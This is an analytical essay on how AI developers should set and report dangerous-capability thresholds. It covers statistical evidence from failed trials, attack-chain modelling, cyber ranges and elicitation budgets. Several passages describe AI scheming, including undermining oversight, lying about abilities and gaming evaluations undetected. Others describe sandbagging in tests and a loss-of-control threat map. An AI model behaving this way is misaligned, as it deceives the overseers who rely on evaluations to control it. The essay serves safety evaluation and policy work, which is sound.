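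*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from the evaluation group METR, is meant for developers that lag behind the leading companies. It has the developer publish two sets of scores, which lets outsiders see the buffer. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. The buffer is the distance between them, and outside specialists can argue about whether it is wide enough. The template leaves the scores blank, so it doesn't specify how large the buffer should be.

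METR also proposes that staff regularly forecast for the chief executive when the developer's models will reach the first, low-cost thresholds. When a model reaches one, staff would have to notify the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation. The developer would then begin more intensive testing and repeat it at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

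### What a failed test proves

Developers often defend a decision not to act by pointing to a hard task that the model failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how many times the model attempted the task.

Suppose a model attempts a task 50 times and always fails. If its true success rate were 6 per cent, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5 per cent. By convention, a chance below 5 per cent is enough to reject the assumed rate. The 50 failures therefore rule out success rates above about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. When every trial fails, the highest rate not ruled out is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

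| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 29 | 10% | 64% |
| 50 | 6% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The last column matters if an attacker can try repeatedly without getting caught. For the 10 per cent threshold in Gekker and colleagues' example, 29 failures would be enough to conclude that a model falls short. A 1 per cent threshold would require about 300.

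The 5 per cent in this calculation is the chance that a model with a 6 per cent success rate would fail all 50 trials. It is unrelated to the 5 per cent in the reporting rule, and it isn't the probability that the model is dangerous. To estimate that probability, the evaluator also has to judge how likely such a success rate was before the test.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the evaluator's setup is as good as an attacker's. More trials reduce random error but don't correct for poor elicitation. A model that refuses the task or fails on purpose may do so in 3,000 trials as easily as in 50.

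### Alert thresholds in use

Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, show what can happen after an alert. The company's main cybersecurity test had 50 challenges, 12 of which it classed as hard. It gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google DeepMind counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

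This score put the model above the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind then looked at preliminary results from 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. The model completed none of them. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level and released it, keeping its cybersecurity safeguards in place.

Thirteen failures alone are fairly weak evidence. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, the model might still be able to complete up to 21 per cent of them. The conclusion is more convincing than this because the model had at least ten attempts at each challenge, and outside testers also found that it struggled with hard tasks. Still, the result shows only that the model was some distance below the critical level, not how far.

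Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro additional cybersecurity tests because its predecessor had reached the alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and the safeguards stayed in place, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

I would count this as a success for the alert, although Gemini 3 Pro's alert added little new information because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached the same threshold. The useful information came from the harder challenges, which Google DeepMind had commissioned because it expected the old ones to become inadequate. An alert threshold stops being useful once every new model passes it, and the evaluator then needs another test between the alert and the critical level.

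Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biological and chemical risks, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. Google DeepMind then revised its framework to focus more on expected real-world harm. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although the company kept its safeguards as a precaution. The change in standard explains this result, because Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well as earlier models on two biology tests. It improved on them in a general biology test, with a notable gain over Deep Think on one part, and showed no significant change in a test of virology troubleshooting.

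The change may have been right, since knowing biology is not the same as being able to help an attacker, and the expert exercises found little benefit to attackers beyond saving time. But it shows the risk of letting a company move its own alert thresholds. In September 2025, Google DeepMind listed extra capability assessments as a possible response when a model reached an alert threshold while still "quite distant" from the critical level. The April 2026 version lists moving the threshold instead. Raising a threshold makes sense if closer study shows that it was too low. The developer should then publish the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a mistake or moved the threshold for its own convenience.

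Outsiders may also not hear of an alert early on. In 2024, Google DeepMind was exploring ways to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when models met its evaluation thresholds. Its current framework does not commit to telling governments at that stage, so the alert threshold mainly triggers reporting inside the company.

### Too many alerts

At a threshold of 5 per cent, nineteen out of twenty reports on borderline models will be false alarms, and people who receive mostly false alarms may stop reading. This alert fatigue weakens the argument for a low threshold, because the reporting rule assumes that a report prevents the loss. If the recipient ignores half of all reports, each report prevents only half as much harm on average. M then falls from 19 to 9.5 times F, and the reporting threshold should rise from 5 to 9.5 per cent. It is unclear how strong the effect would be among readers of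 AI test results, because researchers have rarely studied their reading habits.

The usual reply is to grade the alerts, so that a weak signal gets a cheap response and only a strong one interrupts anybody. The same rule can set every grade. In this invented example, a missed danger costs 190 units:

| Response | Cost if needless | Justified when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in a regular summary | 1 | 0.5% |
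| A report to the developer's safety board | 10 | 5% |
| An urgent alert to a government | 30 | 14% |
| A halt | 100 | 34% |

The table assumes that every response would prevent the whole loss, which overstates the value of those that take little effort. Grading works only if somebody reads the lowest-grade reports. If a summary entry leads anyone to act only one time in ten, it prevents a tenth as much harm, and its threshold rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent.

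CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence, shows another way to protect readers' attention. According to a 1979 account that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could forward it to the final recipients, and it took priority over less urgent traffic. An AI developer could copy this by letting any member of technical staff raise an alert easily and having one team decide which alerts go further. The team would need some independence, because it could also bury an inconvenient result.

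Google DeepMind's framework has some of this grading, because its lower "tracked" levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. But tracked levels are based on the severity of the harm, whereas alert thresholds are based on how close the model is to one particular level. The framework has tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for loss of human control, but none for cyberattacks, where successive Gemini models have reached the alert threshold.

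Grades based on scores alone would also miss gains that are faster than expected. The 20-point buffer was based on an assumed gain of 12 points between tests. If a model gains 22 points in that time, the assumption has failed, and the evaluator should report the jump even if the score is still well below the threshold.

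## What should be reported when a model supplies only some of the steps to harm?

The safety buffer in the laboratory example was based on the score from a single test, but most severe harms take several steps. An attacker may have to plan, get access to equipment or a network, do skilled work and avoid detection, and failing at any of these usually ends the attempt. A model that helps a little with every step can stay below the reporting threshold on each test and still make the whole attack several times more likely to succeed. A model can also excel at one step and add almost no danger, if that step wasn't what was stopping attackers.

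### Precursory capabilities

Developers could report the simpler skills behind a dangerous capability as soon as a model acquires them. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, sets out a scheme for doing this. It calls these skills precursory capabilities and defines them as "but for" skills, without which a certain action is impossible. In its example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be a competent locksmith, which takes skill with tools, precision, good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief has to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

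Their "zoning taxonomy" places these skills in zones along a gradient that ends at a red line, which they define as a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Hand-eye coordination is far from the line because many actions require it. Locksmithing is closer because it leads to more specific skills, such as picking a lock.

Pistillo and Stix illustrate the taxonomy with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's. The zone furthest from the red line contains the abilities to reason about itself and to achieve goals. Closer zones contain, in order, reasoning about who oversees it, reasoning about the need to undermine that oversight, and lying about its abilities or goals during tests. At the red line, the system can game evaluations without anyone noticing. Each skill depends on earlier ones. For example, a system cannot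 reason about undermining its overseers unless it can reason about other people affecting it. Company thresholds, by contrast, are mostly levels of ability with no such causal links.

Under the proposal, developers would report a precursory capability to AI safety institutes when internal tests first reveal it, before they release the model. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and mostly have no power to regulate. They would protect the information more tightly as the capabilities approached the red line, and would alert institutes abroad that could keep it secure. Pistillo and Stix think current reporting comes too late to be useful. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card, with the risk ratings, until August. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) also suggests using these capabilities as triggers for safeguards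 in developers' own policies.

The definition covers skills that an attack needs, but not how much each one matters. Breaking into a vault requires holding the tools as well as picking the lock, but almost anyone can hold the tools. An evaluator also has to know how likely attackers are to fail at each step, and how much the model changes that.

### A four-step chain

Suppose that an attack has four steps, and that an attacker without the model has chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 of getting past them. If each figure is the chance of success for someone who has completed the earlier steps, the chance of completing the attack is:

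*0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024*

That is about 1 in 42. The table shows what happens when a model helps in different places.

| What the model does | Chance of completing the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the third step from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 5 times |
| Raises the first step from 0.8 to 1 | 0.03 | 1.25 times |
| Raises the four steps by 1.25, 1.4, 2 and 1.3 times | 0.109 | 4.55 times |

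Help with the third step does the most damage because that step is the bottleneck. A model that perfected the first step would look impressive on a test because it would never fail, but it would increase the total by only a quarter.

Any rule that considers one step at a time can miss a model like the one in the last row. If an evaluator reports a model only when it at least triples the chance of success on a single step, this model goes unreported, because its largest gain is a doubling. Yet it is nearly as dangerous as the model that relieved the bottleneck. Only the third of the four steps could ever trigger a report under this rule, because a chance cannot rise above 1. A step that starts at 0.5 can at most double, and one that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most a quarter.

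Gains on the easier steps also matter more once the bottleneck is gone. Perfecting the first step adds 0.006 to the total when the third step is at 0.1, but 0.03 when it is at 0.5. An evaluator who decided that a small gain was not worth reporting may need to reconsider after a new model, or someone else's new tool, removes the bottleneck.

### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying the success rates from separate tests of each step rarely gives the true success rate for the whole sequence. Suppose that one novice in ten can complete two hard steps and everyone else fails both. Testing each step on a separate group of novices would give a success rate of 10 per cent for each. Multiplying these gives 1 per cent, but the true figure is 10 per cent, because the same people succeed at both. Multiplication can also overestimate success, because a model may do well on a step when the evaluator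 gives it a clean starting point but badly when it has to work from its own earlier mistakes.

Attackers can also try again. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try the third step three times unnoticed has a 27 per cent chance of getting past it, which raises the overall probability of success from 0.024 to 0.065. A model could make those extra attempts possible just by making each one faster or cheaper, and a test that measures only the success rate per attempt would not detect this.

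A model may also provide another way past a step. Suppose the usual way past the third step still works one time in ten, and the model provides a second way that works three times in ten. An attacker who can try both fails only if both fail, so the chance of getting past the step is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 0.37. The whole attack is now 3.7 times as likely to succeed, although the model has not improved the usual method.

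The "but for" definition also misses capabilities that offer alternative routes to the same harm. A thief can get into a vault by picking the lock or by persuading a guard to open it. Neither skill is strictly necessary, so an evaluator who applied the definition literally would list neither as a precursory capability.

A step that the model does not improve limits the overall chance of success. If the third step is hands-on laboratory work and the model does nothing to improve it, advice on the other steps cannot raise the overall chance above 0.1 per attempt. Such a model can still add considerably to the risk. If it made the other three steps certain, the overall chance would rise about fourfold, from 0.024 to 0.1. The unimproved step is reassuring only if it accounts for nearly all the difficulty. If the other three steps already had a 0.95 chance of success each, making them certain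 would raise the overall chance by only 17 per cent. Human trials are needed to test whether a model really leaves laboratory skill unchanged.

### Attack chains with estimated numbers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built chains of this kind for nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. For each type of attack, they multiplied the chance of completing every step by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year and the damage from a successful attack. Where a step has several possible methods, they specified whether attackers need all of them, can try several until one works, or must commit to one.

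Experts estimated the chance of completing each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, which allowed for dependence between steps. They were not asked about steps that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time. This shortcut is reasonable because the success rate of such a step can rise by at most 18 per cent, from 85 to 100 per cent.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much a model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty would help attackers in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. With the best models of late 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios.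 If that is right, an evaluator who looks only at the chance of success will miss much of the added risk, because increases in the other three factors multiply the total in the same way.

The numbers are weak. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts sometimes estimated a rise in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The humans also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. A chain like this is more useful for finding which steps matter, which lack a suitable test, and which estimates the experts should debate. Social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, was one area without a suitable test.

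Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar chain but do not make their lowest cyber threshold depend on it. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete an entire simulated attack at all. No model released before 2026 had done so, and they think a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a particular percentage. Multiplying their estimates for the steps of the ransomware attack gives an 8.4% chance of success, while the best model they list completed a simulated network attack in 60% of its attempts. These are different attacks, so the gap does not prove the estimates wrong, but it shows that a product of estimates may reveal little about what a model can do on the whole task, and why measuring that directly might be preferable.

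### Testing the parts and testing the whole

A component test measures one skill, while an end-to-end test checks whether the model can complete the whole chain of steps. In cybersecurity, evaluators run end-to-end tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built several.

The AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network, in which the model must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in nine groups, and a model may use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text it reads and writes), according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network. The Institute acknowledged that, as of July 2026,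 the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts.

The institute released a much harder range, Zero Energy, in December. It has stronger security controls and no planted route for the model to find, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

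| Model | Range | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The Last Ones | 1.7 of 32, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | 6 of 10 |
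| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Not given | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All | 12 of 12 |

The step counts come from Anterola and colleagues, and the spring completion figures from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In an earlier round, the results were 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

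The institute also tests single skills with a set of 95 narrow tasks. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent, Mythos Preview 68.6, GPT-5.4 52.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These scores suggest steady progress, but only the top two models had ever completed The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise described "continued improvement" on single challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks.

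Much of this difference arises because the success rates of the individual steps multiply. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 90 per cent of the time would complete the whole chain only 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it would complete the chain 19 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent, 52 per cent. A rise from 90 to 98 per cent, which looks small on a component test, therefore makes the complete attack 15 times as likely. In real runs, a model can go back and retry a step, which raises its chance of finishing, but small gains per step still produce large gains over the whole chain.

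The gains that matter most for a long chain therefore come when component tests are nearly saturated and can no longer detect them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the AI security company Irregular found that the model solved 20 of 22 component challenges at least once, which leaves little room to measure the next model. On a 22-task test, models with success rates of 95 and 99 per cent would typically differ by about one task. But they would complete 19 and 72 per cent of 32-step attacks, respectively.

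End-to-end tests measure the danger better than step counts do, but they give less warning. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went straight from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". An evaluator who reported only complete attacks would have had nothing to report on this range until a model could do it reliably. On The Last Ones, by contrast, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 11 to 16 before any model finished. An evaluator who reported models once they got halfway through the chain would have flagged Claude Opus 4.6 two months before the first completion. But step counts can overstate how close a model is to finishing, because the remaining steps may be the hardest.

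### How much a range result proves

The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose requires more trials than evaluators have usually run. They report a success rate below 5 per cent for several models that failed all ten attempts, but ten failures exclude only rates above about 26 per cent. The low step counts are better evidence that those models were far from finishing.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But a single success always meets this condition with the type of interval they chose, so the requirement has no effect. That is tolerable for a reporting threshold, because one complete attack is reason enough to tell someone. An action threshold would be better defined as a success rate, with enough trials to measure it.

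Results also depend on how much computing the model can use during an attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose with the amount of computing and did not plateau. Increasing it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. A report that a model failed should therefore state the computing budget, because an attacker may have a larger one.

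GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, which rules out success rates below about 78 per cent. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost an estimated $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Those costs would deter few attackers from trying again. But as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

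Success on one range also does not guarantee success elsewhere. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". These limits do not weaken the case for reporting the Zero Energy result. They matter more when a company chooses safeguards, because it needs to know how the model performs against defenders who respond. The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

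### Combining models and tools

An attacker can use more than one model. Suppose one company's model raises the chance of completing the second step of the invented chain from 0.5 to 0.9, and another company's model raises the chance of completing the third from 0.1 to 0.2. The first model makes the attack 1.8 times as likely to succeed, and the second makes it twice as likely. An attacker who uses both is 3.6 times as likely to succeed. If both companies report only gains of threefold or more, neither reports anything, even if each has correctly calculated its own model's effect on the whole chain.

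An attacker could use a strong model that refuses harmful requests for the innocent-looking steps, and a weaker model without safeguards for the rest. Similarly, scientific software that only experts can operate may become useful to a novice once a general model explains how to run it. Testing the software or the model alone would miss the danger of combining them.

There is less published evidence on combinations of models than on single models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" in cybersecurity, because attackers use models together with supporting software and tools. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the point about supporting software is hard to dispute. At a minimum, an evaluator can test a model with tools that an attacker could easily obtain,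 including other companies' public models. Combinations that involve competitors' unreleased models are harder to find, because a developer cannot test those models. A government body that received partial results from several developers could at least notice when the results cover different steps of the same attack.

### When the AI system takes every step itself

Some threat models have no human attacker. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces how people could lose control of an AI system that a developer uses to automate its AI research. The main worry is that a system whose goals conflict with the developer's could pass those goals on to the systems it helps build. The map covers only pathways in which the AI system carries out the actions itself.

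Apollo's map applies when three conditions all hold: the developer uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is misaligned and inclined to scheme. Dangerous-capability evaluations address only the second. The developer already knows whether the first holds, and several leading developers have publicly said they use AI extensively in their research. The third is the hardest to check because a scheming system, by definition, tries to hide its scheming. Since the map assumes misalignment, it does not show how likely a loss of control is. Apollo also does not assume that the system would carry out every action perfectly or escape detection.

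The same test result can therefore matter more at one company than at another. A model that lies about its abilities during a test is a more urgent concern if it also writes the code for its successor than if it only answers customers' questions. The risk can also rise without any change in scores, for instance when a developer lets the model start training runs without approval. A developer that reports only test results would omit this change in permissions.

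### Which partial results deserve a report?

Reporting every precursory capability would produce many reports about ordinary skills. The taxonomy for scheming, for example, starts with the ability to achieve goals, which any useful AI system has. The value of such a report depends on how common the skill is among harmless models. Suppose that 5 per cent of new models are dangerous and that all of those have a certain skill. If 90 per cent of harmless models also have it, finding the skill raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 to only 5.5 per cent, compared with 34 per cent if 10 per cent of harmless models have it. Most skills far from the red line are common among harmless models, so reporting them would mainly cause alert fatigue.

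Pistillo and Stix would limit the volume of reporting somewhat by having developers share a skill when they first identify it, rather than every time a model shows it. They also want developers to agree on a single list, so that the institutes don't have to compare many different ones. But they aim to identify all possible precursory capabilities, and a complete list for a complicated attack could be very long. The list might also put skills in the wrong order. The taxonomy is based on the assumption that some skills must come before others, but some tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI systems, and the reverse, so an order based on human learning may not apply to them.

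The list is more useful for showing that a model is safe. If a skill is necessary and a model lacks it, the model cannot have the dangerous capability, however well it does on everything else. A developer can therefore make a strong case for safety by showing that the model lacks one necessary skill, provided that the skill has no substitute and the evaluator tried hard enough to elicit it. The first model to acquire a necessary skill that all its predecessors lacked should be reported, because the developer can no longer cite the lack of that skill as evidence of safety.

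For other partial results, a better rule is to report any substantial improvement at a bottleneck, and any set of smaller gains that together exceed a limit. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity already refers to removing bottlenecks. Evaluators can derive the limit on combined gains from the increase permitted in the risk calculation. If that calculation permits at most a threefold rise in the chance of success, the reporting threshold should be lower, perhaps a doubling. Under this rule, evaluators would report the model that raises the chance of success at the third step of the invented chain to 0.5 and the one that raises it modestly at all four steps, but not the one that only perfects the first step.

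Combining the gains also combines their errors. If each of the four estimated gains were off by a factor of 1.3 in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 2.9. The true increase, estimated at 4.55-fold, could then be as low as 1.6-fold or as high as 13-fold. A range that wide would be a poor basis for halting a release, but it is good enough for a report that includes the range.

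Evaluators will seldom have a good test for every step, but they can still calculate the most an untested step could raise the total, because the chance of success at any step cannot exceed 1. If the evaluator in the example had not tested the fourth step, where the chance starts at 0.6, the gains on the other three would multiply to 3.5. Assuming the model does not make the fourth step harder, the total gain would be between 3.5 and 5.8, and the decision to report would be the same anywhere in that range. If the evaluator had tested everything except the bottleneck, the total could be anywhere from 2.3 to 23, so a developer who can fund only one more test should test the step that stops the most attackers.

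## How hard must evaluators work to draw out a capability?

The calculations so far have taken a model's score as given. A high score shows that the model has an ability, but a low one may only mean that the evaluator used a poor prompt, gave the model too little time or stopped after one attempt. A low score is evidence of safety only if the evaluator tried at least as hard as a capable attacker would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets a stricter standard, that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and describes it as extremely hard to achieve. Attackers who obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can do almost anything to it that the evaluators can.

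Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes one way to apply such a standard. The developer runs its tests with "bounding adversaries", who stand in for the people it does not trust and are at least as dangerous. If they cannot cause harm with the model, weaker attackers presumably cannot either. But if the model is openly released, the developer probably cannot find testers who match the entire machine-learning research community, which may keep improving the model for years. The developer then has to forecast how far elicitation will improve and keep checking the forecast.

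Research cited by the UK's AI Security Institute found that elicitation can raise a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Google DeepMind at first planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, so better elicitation alone could raise performance as much as the growth in compute between two rounds of tests.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

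Prompting takes the least effort. An evaluator can rephrase a question, add worked examples, or ask the model to reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). In best-of-N sampling, the model produces several answers and a scoring rule picks the best. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling, though it believed the resulting gap was small. But both techniques require little beyond extra computing, so even an amateur attacker might use them.

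Tools let a model run code, look things up or operate specialist software. Agent software, often called a scaffold, connects the model to its tools and feeds the results back to it. Setting these up mainly requires engineering time, much of it spent on mundane work. If a model fails because a program it needs is missing, the failure is not evidence about its ability, and the evaluator may not notice the cause without reading the record of the run.

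More elaborate agent software does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's agent software with Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding products. Neither product did better than METR's default software when running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One version of METR's software simply has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. The finding suggests that evaluators lose little by using simple software for tasks like METR's, although an attacker might still gain from software built for a particular attack.

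### More computing time

The best-measured gains of 2026 came from letting models work for longer. Evaluators usually cap the tokens, steps or hours a model may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, the caps rarely changed the results, because models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other subjects. It measured cyber ability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need.

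| What the evaluators changed | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | AISI's narrow cyber tasks, leading models | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
| 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | The same tasks, one recent model | Time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| 10 million to 50 million tokens | A subset of AISI's cyber tasks | Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with the larger budget |
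| 1 million to 10 million tokens | Two public software-engineering tests | Performance rose by about 25 per cent |
| Budgets of up to 5 million tokens | Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions | Performance rose by about 22 per cent |
| Larger budgets | HealthBench, a medical test | No gain beyond the usual budget |
| Claude Code or Codex in place of METR's software | METR's tasks | No gain |

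If a developer had set a cyber threshold at eight hours, the leading models would have fallen well short of it with the small budget and passed it easily with the large one. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. AISI therefore recommends reporting how performance changes with the budget, instead of a single score.

A token cap affects the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly with the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks,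 even by models that could complete one with a larger budget.

A low token cap also understates how fast capabilities are growing. Among models released over the year before the study, time horizons grew about 60 per cent faster when AISI measured them at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra compute. A safety buffer based on the 2.5-million-token trend would be too narrow.

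Evaluators can use large token budgets at relatively modest cost. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, 20 attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost $19,000. But returns diminish, because each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. At that rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

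A small token cap is still useful for comparing models over time. The AI Security Institute keeps its 2.5-million-token limit for this purpose because, without it, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate their time horizons. But a score obtained under this limit is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

Extra compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. This may be why HealthBench scores levelled off. Scores for advice on laboratory work may level off too, since the model cannot run the experiment. AISI notes that even for software, some of METR's results show less benefit from very large budgets.

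### Repeated attempts

If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p*, the chance that it fails all *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. At $10 a run, those 20 attempts would cost an attacker $200.

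This is the right measure when the attacker can recognise a success and failed attempts have few consequences. An attacker breaking into a computer system can often recognise success, because they either gain access or do not. But if the first failure alerts the defenders, the relevant figure is the 5 per cent.

The formula also overstates the danger when an attacker cannot tell success from failure. Suppose a novice asks a model the same laboratory question 20 times and gets 20 answers, one of which is right. If the novice has to pick one at random, the chance of choosing correctly is 5 per cent, the same as after asking once.

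Even a rough check changes this a great deal. Suppose the novice recognises every right answer but also accepts one wrong answer in ten. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 right ones and 95 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is right about 34 per cent of the time. A novice who takes the first of the 20 answers to pass gets a right one about 33 per cent of the time, allowing for the small chance that none passes. Carrying out the procedure would be a better check, but each trial takes time and materials, so *k* would then be the number of trials the attacker can run, however many answers the model can write.

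Evaluators can also go wrong by putting a success rate averaged across tasks into the formula. A model may average 5 per cent on a set of 20 tasks because it always solves one and never solves the other 19. Giving it 20 attempts at each task would leave its score at 5 per cent, but the formula gives 64 per cent. It is safer to run the repeated attempts and count the tasks the model solves at least once.

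Repeating short runs does not replace longer ones. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens use as much compute as one attempt of 50 million, but on The Last Ones all ten would have stopped too early. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go into hopeless runs. An attacker trying to minimize this cost would choose the budget where it is lowest. A state that cares more about success than cost might spend much more, so an evaluator whose threat model includes states should also test with larger budgets.

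### Refusals, further training and expert users

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can look less able than it is. Suppose the model with the 62 per cent score refused 20 of 100 questions and answered 62 of the other 80 correctly. If it would do equally well on the questions it refused, its real score is about 78 per cent, just below the action threshold of 80 in the earlier example. Testing a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse, removes this uncertainty. The developer has to make that version and guard it closely, because it would be useful to an attacker. The helpful-only version's score does not show what the public could do with the released model, so a report should state which version the evaluator tested.

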